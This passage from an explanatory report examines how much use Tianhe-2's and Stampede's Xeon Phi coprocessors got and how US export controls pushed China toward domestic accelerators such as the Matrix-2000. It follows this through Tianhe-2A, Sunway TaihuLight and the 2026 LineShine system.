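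That was still a large gain, and some programs ran at very large scale. The aerodynamics code used 7,168 nodes and 1.376 million cores on a grid of 682 billion points. A simulation of how calcium spreads inside heart cells ran at 1.27 petaflop/s on 4,096 nodes, or 9% of their peak. According to Lu's slides, ordinary applications on large machines sustained less than 5–10% of peak, while winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications, reached around 30%. Researchers also screened about 304,000 compounds against 1,100 possible drug targets, which took 334 million docking calculations. Other users simulated the effect of neutrino mass on the history of the universe, and the air pressure when high-speed trains enter tunnels.

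The best-documented program on Tianhe-2 is SeisSol, an earthquake simulator from Munich. Heinecke, Breuer and colleagues reworked it for the Xeon Phi with help from Intel and NUDT engineers, and became finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize. *Petascale High Order Dynamic Rupture Earthquake Simulations on Heterogeneous Supercomputers* (2014) describes the work. SeisSol divides the ground into tetrahedra and calculates how a fault breaks and how the waves then spread. Calculating the waves takes a lot of regular arithmetic on small matrices, so the team did it on the coprocessors. Meanwhile, the host Xeons calculated the rupture and handled messages between nodes.

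SeisSol reached 8.6 petaflop/s on 8,192 nodes, about 31% of their peak. Heinecke and colleagues projected 18–20 petaflop/s for the full machine, which is optimistic, since scaling the measured rate proportionally gives about 17. The 8.6 petaflop/s came from a scaling test on a simple cube of ground, in which each card had the same amount of work regardless of the number of nodes.

Their model of a real event, the 1992 Landers earthquake in California, was harder. It had a fixed size of 191 million tetrahedra, so each card had less to do as the number of nodes grew. Bader, Breuer and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Rupture Earthquake Simulations on Petascale Heterogeneous Supercomputers*, gave these results for the same team's code on three machines:

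| Landers earthquake | Nodes used | Coprocessors per node | Petaflop/s | Share of peak, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | 7,000 | 3 | 3.3 | 14% |
| Stampede | 6,144 | 1 | 2.0 | 23% |
| SuperMUC (Germany) | 9,216 | 0 | 1.3 | 41% |

The code ran fastest on Tianhe-2, but only 1.65 times as fast as on Stampede, despite using more than three times as many coprocessors. It kept more than 85% parallel efficiency on both machines when it used one card per node, but the time spent exchanging messages limited its performance when it used two or three. The team did its full production run on SuperMUC, which had only ordinary Xeons. That run took seven and a quarter hours to simulate 42 seconds of shaking.

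SeisSol's 8.6 petaflop/s remained the record for a seismic simulation until 2017, when a team at the San Diego Supercomputer Center reached 10.4 petaflop/s on a machine with Knights Landing processors, according to SDSC (2017). Knights Corner could do serious science at this scale, but it took a team of specialists working with Intel on a problem that suited the chip.

### The criticism of 2014

Some Chinese scientists doubted from the start that they could use Tianhe-2. In 2013 Cao Jun, a leader of the Daya Bay neutrino experiment near Shenzhen, said his team had no interest in it. Chen reported in *World's fastest computer, Tianhe-2, might get very little use* that Cao thought the experiment's huge volumes of data would overwhelm the machine, and that a slower computer in Beijing could do the job faster and more cheaply. His objection was sensible for work limited by moving data, but it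 would have applied to most machines built for a high Linpack score.

The complaints grew in June 2014, when researchers met Guangzhou's deputy mayor. Tianhe-2 had cost about 2.5 billion yuan, and users ultimately had to pay for its electricity, which cost 400,000 to 600,000 yuan (about $65,000 to $100,000) a day. It had served 120 clients and was running at 34% of capacity, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's world-beating supercomputer fails to impress some potential clients*. Chi Xuebin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing centre, compared the machine to "a giant with a super body" without the software to match. The project had spent its money on hardware, so clients had to write their own programs, which Chi said would take some of them years or even a decade.

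Yuan Xuefeng, the director of the Guangzhou centre, replied that the bill might look large but the calculations could save years of experiments, and promised to train more programmers. *China's Supercomputing Strategy Called Out* (Trader, 2014) reported that Lu also answered the critics, pointing to uses in energy, weather, aviation, medicine and manufacturing, and to SeisSol's Gordon Bell nomination. She rejected the charge that the machine was only "theoretically powerful", because Linpack measures actual performance.

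Lu's defence of its energy use was weaker. She said that TOP500 figures put Tianhe-2 nearly level with two US machines, Titan and Sequoia, and that it used far less energy than Japan's K computer. This is true per calculation, but the electricity bill depended on total power, and Tianhe-2 drew more than twice as much as Titan and 40% more than K. Lu largely agreed with the critics about software, and said that China was "still behind".

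The 34% figure needs some care, because trial operations had begun only that April and any new supercomputer takes time to fill. It also doesn't show how many jobs used the coprocessors. The complaint about software is more informative, because NUDT had chosen the Xeon Phi partly because users could keep their familiar tools. A year after the machine topped the list, users were still complaining that they had to write the programs themselves.

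### Stampede

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for Stampede after TACC won a competition in 2011. *Stampede 2* (Feldman, 2016) gives the machine's cost as $27.5 million. It had 6,400 nodes built by Dell, each with two eight-core Xeons and at least one SE10P card. HPCwire's *Saddling Phi for TACC’s Stampede* (2013) counted 6,880 cards in all, so 480 nodes had two. The nodes arrived well before the cards, so TACC's staff had to install every card by hand, which took nearly 150,000 screws.

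Stampede entered the TOP500 in seventh place in November 2012 and rose to sixth in June 2013. Its ordinary processors had a peak of 2.2 petaflop/s, and its coprocessors had a peak of 7.4 petaflop/s, or 77% of the total.

TACC chose the Xeon Phi for much the same reason as NUDT. In *One Year, 7,000 Xeon Phi Cards* (Hemsoth, 2014), Dan Stanzione, TACC's acting director, said that users would have to expose more parallelism in their programs on any accelerator, but that the x86 programming model was familiar to the most people. TACC took less of a risk than NUDT, because Stampede would still be a large conventional supercomputer if nobody used the cards.

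Few people used Stampede's coprocessors for most of 2013. In September, Lockwood (2013) examined the public usage records of XSEDE, the national network that allocated most of Stampede's time, in *Intel's Xeon Phi Uptake Measured from Real Users*. Jobs that required a coprocessor went to a separate queue, so Lockwood could count them. They had used 1.5 million core-hours since January, plus at most 2 million more in a queue for testing. Jobs in the normal queue had used 286 million. Lockwood put the share of time that didn't involve the coprocessors at over 94%, but these three totals imply a share closer to 99%. Only 138 XSEDE users had ever submitted a coprocessor job.

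Much of that small amount was preparation. The biggest user used 22% of the coprocessor time to adapt an earthquake code, and the second biggest used 17% to develop tools that generate Xeon Phi programs automatically. A parallel programming class used 4%. More than half of the jobs ran on a single node.

Lockwood acknowledged that these data had limits. Programs in the normal queue could use a card through Intel's math library without declaring it, and TACC counted over 400 users when it included time allocated outside XSEDE. More importantly, the cards did not pass their acceptance tests until August 2013, although people could use them before then. Coprocessor use had also grown quickly since May. But TACC charged nothing for the cards, so cost can't explain why people didn't use them.

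By February 2014, Stanzione reported that the coprocessors' share of each month's cycles had grown from 1–2% to 10–20%. The lower figure fits Lockwood's data, so the growth is credible, though Stanzione did not explain how TACC measured it. Even at 20%, most of the machine's theoretical performance went unused.

Whether this was a waste depends on the price. A TACC official cited by Lockwood said the cards made up 9% of the system's cost. If that and the $27.5 million are both right, TACC paid about $360 per card, compared with Intel's list price of $2,649 for the 5110P. At $360 each, the cards could be worth buying even if only a minority of users used them. Lockwood warned that the calculation would change for a machine with three or four cards per node (Tianhe-2 had three), where the money might be better spent on ordinary processors.

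Stampede as a whole ran more than eight million jobs for over 10,000 people, according to *Stampede 2* (Stanzione, Barth and colleagues, 2017). Earthquake scientists used it to forecast damaging earthquakes in California, and their forecast feeds into the national hazard maps used for building codes. A team at Pennsylvania State University used it to add aircraft radar data to tropical storm forecasts, which cut the errors by 15–40%. Stampede also helped analyse data from LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves.

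Few of these achievements are good evidence of what Knights Corner could do, because most jobs ran only on the Xeons. The clearest exception is a 200-million-atom model of a complete influenza virus. Rommie Amaro's group in San Diego ran it on the coprocessors to study the surface proteins that interact with cells and drugs. The group used NAMD, which was the most-used program on the machine, with 13.5% of the time in one sample of jobs.

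Stanzione and colleagues admitted in 2017 that adoption of the coprocessors "remains far from universal", and that GPUs had the same problem. Some of the reasons were practical. Each job took a whole node, so a program that ran only on the Xeons or only on the card left the other idle. A card's 8 GB of memory was too little for many native programs, which ran only on the card, and the card needed extra host software to use the network at good speed.

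TACC had planned to replace 1,600 of the cards with second-generation Knights Landing ones. But Knights Landing was going to be available sooner as a standalone processor, so TACC bought 508 complete new nodes instead and installed them in May 2016. It retired the original Stampede in 2017 and replaced it with Stampede2, a $30 million machine with about 4,200 Knights Landing nodes and 1,736 nodes with ordinary Skylake Xeons. TACC had considered GPUs for Stampede2, but judged that only about 30% of users' requests were for work suited to GPUs.

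Stampede2 let researchers choose between Intel's Skylake and Knights Landing (Xeon Phi) processors. Two Skylake chips were about as fast as one Knights Landing chip and used more power, but they became more popular because they took less programming work, according to Salazar in *Stampede*. When TACC closed Stampede2 in November 2023, it kept the Skylake nodes for Stampede3 and dropped the Xeon Phi nodes.

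## Why did the United States cut off Chinese centres, and what followed?

The United States cut off Tianhe-2's designers in two steps. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed an export licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain projects with Inspur, the Chinese manufacturer that had delivered Tianhe-2's first nodes. Intel applied, and the department refused the licence. On 18 February 2015 the department added NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. The press reported both steps in April 2015.

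### The refused licence

Intel disclosed the refusal in a short statement, quoted in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, that referred to "specific previously disclosed supercomputer projects" without naming them. Tianhe-2 was almost certainly one. Yutong Lu, its deputy chief designer, said in Scientific Computing World's *An open invitation to work on the worlds fastest computer* that the Chinese side learned of the embargo when Intel stopped its support around the end of September 2014. Until then, Intel and NUDT engineers had been working together on faults in the Knights Corner cards. "We had many problems with the stability of Phi," said Lu, who blamed them on Phi being a first-generation product.

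Intel had sold Xeons to Chinese supercomputer builders for years. Many export controls apply to a type of product, such as chips above a certain speed, but the Entity List applies to particular customers, so it can stop them from buying a chip that other Chinese buyers can order freely. US regulations also let officials require a licence for a particular sale by notifying the exporter, and they apparently did so in August 2014. According to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*, Inspur was not on the list.

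### The rule of February 2015

A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the Entity List. It can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. To add one, it must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

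The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains in two sentences why the committee listed the four Chinese institutions. It says that NUDT had used American processors, boards and coprocessors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". In the regulations, that term includes research on nuclear explosives as well as their design and testing.

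The committee published no evidence for this belief and did not reply when The Register asked for its reasons. It may have had intelligence that it could not release. Lu rejected the allegation and said that Tianhe-2 was an open machine for basic science and technology. The Hartree Centre, a British computing centre, had gained access to it under an agreement signed in May 2014. But this access doesn't rule out weapons work, because foreign scientists and weapons designers can use the same machine.

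Some of the work Lu presented had possible military uses. One program used 998,400 cores to simulate combustion in a scramjet, an engine that can power hypersonic missiles. This somewhat supports a general concern about military research, but it isn't evidence of nuclear work.

The rule required a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, including ordinary parts and software as well as fast chips. It applied whether a listed institution was the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, so NUDT could not legally avoid it by having Inspur place the order. The bureau skipped the usual public consultation because advance notice might have led the institutions to hurry their purchases or set up aliases. Goods already on their way to a port that day could still leave the country.

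Officials would review applications for the four Chinese institutions case by case. The same rule listed seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates for supporting the Haqqani Network, which the United States classes as a terrorist organisation, and their applications faced a presumption of denial. The Chinese institutions got milder treatment on paper, but this did little to help Tianhe-2 because the department had already refused Intel's application.

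The rule controlled new shipments and transfers, so Tianhe-2 could keep using the chips it already had. Its Knights Corner cards stayed in service, and TOP500 (2017) still listed them that June. NUDT lost the planned upgrade to Knights Landing, the next Xeon Phi. According to Lu, NUDT had already upgraded the network for the new cards and would only have had to swap them in when they arrived.

### Matrix-2000 and Tianhe-2A

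In July 2015, five months after the listing, Lu presented a replacement at a conference in Frankfurt. The Matrix-2000, or "China Accelerator", came from NUDT's work on digital signal processors, chips that process streams of data such as radar signals. The Next Platform reported from the conference that NUDT had been developing these chips for several years. NUDT now had to adapt one for scientific computing and write an operating system, compiler, driver and libraries for it.

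The finished chip had 128 cores in four groups of 32, and each core could do 16 double-precision operations per cycle. HPCwire (2017) gave its peak from a report by Jack Dongarra:

4 × 32 × 16 × 1.2 GHz = 2,458 gigaflop/s

This was almost two and a half times the peak of the Knights Corner card it replaced, at a slightly lower rated power (240 watts against 270). NUDT told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made the chip but did not want the manufacturing process disclosed.

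Each node of the rebuilt machine, Tianhe-2A, had two of these accelerators and two of the same Intel Xeons as before:

| | Tianhe-2 | Tianhe-2A |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,000 | 17,792 |
| Intel host CPUs | 32,000 | 35,584 |
| Accelerators | 48,000 Knights Corner | 35,584 Matrix-2000 |
| Main memory (petabytes) | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Peak (petaflop/s) | 54.9 | 100.7 |
| Linpack (petaflop/s) | 33.9 | 61.4 |
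| Power (megawatts) | 17.8 | about 18 |

Tianhe-2A therefore had 3,584 more Intel processors than the original, despite the embargo. Lu had said in 2015 that Intel delivered enough Xeons for about 18,000 nodes before the supply stopped. This is plausible because the extra chips were the 2013 model. Intel's processors now contributed only about 8% of the machine's peak performance.

In September 2017, NUDT announced a peak of 95 petaflop/s. TOP500 lists 100.7 petaflop/s with the same number of cores, so NUDT probably raised the clock rate slightly. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, thought a Linpack result above 70 or 80 petaflop/s was unlikely, and the actual result was well below that.

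Memory was the chip's main weakness. In 2015 NUDT planned to give each accelerator 32 to 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) reported that the final version used DDR4, the ordinary server memory of the time. Dongarra's report lists eight memory channels, which would provide about 154 GB per second. Knights Corner's cores could use roughly the same bandwidth in practice, but they could do less than half as much arithmetic. Knights Landing's fast memory delivered more than 400 GB per second.

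Dongarra wrote that the Matrix-2000 performed at about the level of Knights Landing and called this "an impressive result". The comparison is fair for peak arithmetic, where the Chinese chip was about 20% slower, but it would be much too generous for the many programs limited by memory bandwidth.

Measured by Linpack, energy efficiency rose 80%, from 1.9 gigaflop/s per watt for Tianhe-2 to about 3.4 for Tianhe-2A. The Next Platform gave a higher figure of 5.3 for Tianhe-2A because it used peak performance for that machine, but Linpack for Tianhe-2.

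Tianhe-2A entered the TOP500 in fourth place in June 2018 and was 31st in June 2025. It is missing from the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), although its score would still have ranked 46th. The centre may have retired it or stopped reporting it.

### Sunway TaihuLight

Long before Tianhe-2A was ready, China had built a faster supercomputer without American processors. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, took first place from Tianhe-2 in June 2016 with a Linpack result of 93 petaflop/s. It had 40,960 nodes, each with a single 260-core SW26010 processor designed in Shanghai. The processor's peak was about 3 teraflop/s, similar to Knights Landing's, and the machine used less power than Tianhe-2.

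TaihuLight was probably not China's answer to the ban, though commentators often treat it as one. It topped the TOP500 list 16 months after the Entity List rule and 22 months after Intel received its notice, which is very little time to design a new processor, make more than 40,000 of them and build the machine. Its predecessor, Sunway BlueLight in Jinan, used a 16-core Chinese processor, and *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application* (Lu, 2015) dates the Jinan centre to 2012. It is unclear exactly when work began on TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, but it was almost certainly before the ban. The SW26010's designers were a separate group from NUDT, and none of them was on the 2015 Entity List.

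TaihuLight had the same weakness as the Matrix-2000, but to a greater degree. In his September 2016 slides, *International HPC Activities*, Dongarra calculated that its processor could do 22 operations for every byte it read from memory, compared with about seven for either generation of Xeon Phi. This lowered its score on HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on moving data than Linpack does. TaihuLight reached 0.32 petaflop/s in 2016, about 0.3% of its peak. Tianhe-2, with its Knights Corner cards, had reached 0.58 petaflop/s and still ranked above TaihuLight on HPCG in June 2017.

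Programs also needed extensive rewriting for TaihuLight. Without changes, they ran only on the four management cores of each processor and left the other 256 cores idle. Ten people adapted one atmosphere model, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000. Even so, teams using TaihuLight produced three of the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize.

### Did the ban slow China or spur it?

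Critics thought from the beginning that the ban would backfire. The Register predicted in April 2015 that it might slow China slightly but would hurt Intel and encourage Beijing to spend more on its own processors. A shell company could also buy Xeons on the open market and send them to China. The article cited Michael Hayden, a former head of the US National Security Agency, who had written that month that he had come to see earlier restrictions on fast chips as "undermining the global competitiveness of the U.S. computer industry". He believed the industry's health mattered more to the agency than a speed advantage over any one country.

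Later events partly supported the critics. Dongarra summarised China's approach after the listing as "Anything but from the US", and reported that its future exascale machine would use no American chips. Lu said in July 2015 that NUDT's next system would have a Chinese host processor too. If the ban caused these decisions, the United States lost a large customer and some influence over what that customer could build.

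If US officials had good reason to think that Tianhe-2 was helping to develop nuclear weapons, they could hardly let Intel double the machine's speed and send engineers to fix its faults. Ending that help had some value even if China could eventually manage alone. But the ban also turned a change of cards into a project to develop a new chip and all its software. Users had to adapt programs they had tuned for the Xeon Phi to an accelerator with less than half the memory bandwidth of the one they had expected.

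The ban probably delayed the upgrade by one to two years, measured from Intel's launch of Knights Landing in June 2016, though the exact length is hard to determine. Before the ban, observers had expected Tianhe-2 to pass 100 petaflop/s in time for the November 2015 list, according to The Next Platform, but NUDT would have missed that date anyway because Knights Landing had not yet launched. Lu estimated the delay at about a year. NUDT then hoped to finish in 2016, but the upgrade was only a quarter complete in September 2017, and the new Linpack result first appeared in June 2018.

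Dongarra wrote that NUDT took "about two years" to design and build the replacement. That understates the work, because NUDT started from a signal processor it already had. But Lu's presentation of July 2015 doesn't prove that the chip was nearly finished when the ban began. The version Lu showed had cores that bundled several operations into one long instruction, as signal processors often do, while Dongarra described the 2017 version as having simpler cores with 256-bit vector units. NUDT may have redesigned much of the chip in between, which would help to explain why it was late.

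The faster China produced its replacements, the weaker the critics' case that the ban caused them, because China must have done more of the work before the ban. China already had several reasons to want its own chips. NUDT had built its own network and front-end processors for Tianhe-2 in 2013. Timothy Prickett Morgan, co-editor of The Platform, wrote in March 2015 that the Chinese government distrusted foreign chips for the same reason that the US government was nervous about Huawei's machines.

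On this evidence, the ban had modest effects. It delayed one machine, made it worse than planned, and pushed NUDT to turn a research project into a production accelerator. It had little to do with TaihuLight. Whether the delay was worth the lost sales depends mostly on whether the nuclear allegation was true, which can't be determined from the public record.

### Later listings and LineShine

The United States extended the controls from Intel's customers to China's own chip designers. In June 2019 it listed the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related chip companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, with a presumption that export licences for them would be denied. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019) reports that officials named Sugon, the institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's work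 on exascale computing. Sugon was more exposed than the others because its exascale design relied on processor technology licensed from AMD. The government also added four aliases that it said NUDT had used since 2015, which suggests the bureau's worry about false names had been reasonable.

The United States added seven more organisations to the Entity List in April 2021, again with a presumption that export licences would be denied. They included the centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen, the Shanghai designers of TaihuLight's processor, and the chip company Phytium. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave broader grounds than in 2015, citing support for China's military and its modernisation as well as weapons of mass destruction. As in 2015, it published no supporting evidence.

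Around that time China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. Two of them, OceanLight and NUDT's Tianhe-3, became known through papers for the Gordon Bell Prize. Specialists have long believed that China had exascale machines before it reported one. If the US export-control listings caused this secrecy, they made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the controls were working.

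China returned to first place in June 2026 with LineShine, which reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack, about 36 times Tianhe-2A's result. It uses 304-core Chinese processors and a Chinese network, with no separate accelerators, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The machine is at the Shenzhen centre that the United States listed in 2021. Its chief designer is Lu, now at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). LineShine kept its lead in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

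LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, but uses 42% more power. It also leads on HPCG, where TaihuLight had done badly, so its designers seem to have fixed the memory problem of China's earlier chips. But it reaches less than half of El Capitan's speed on a version of Linpack that allows the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might show more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI.
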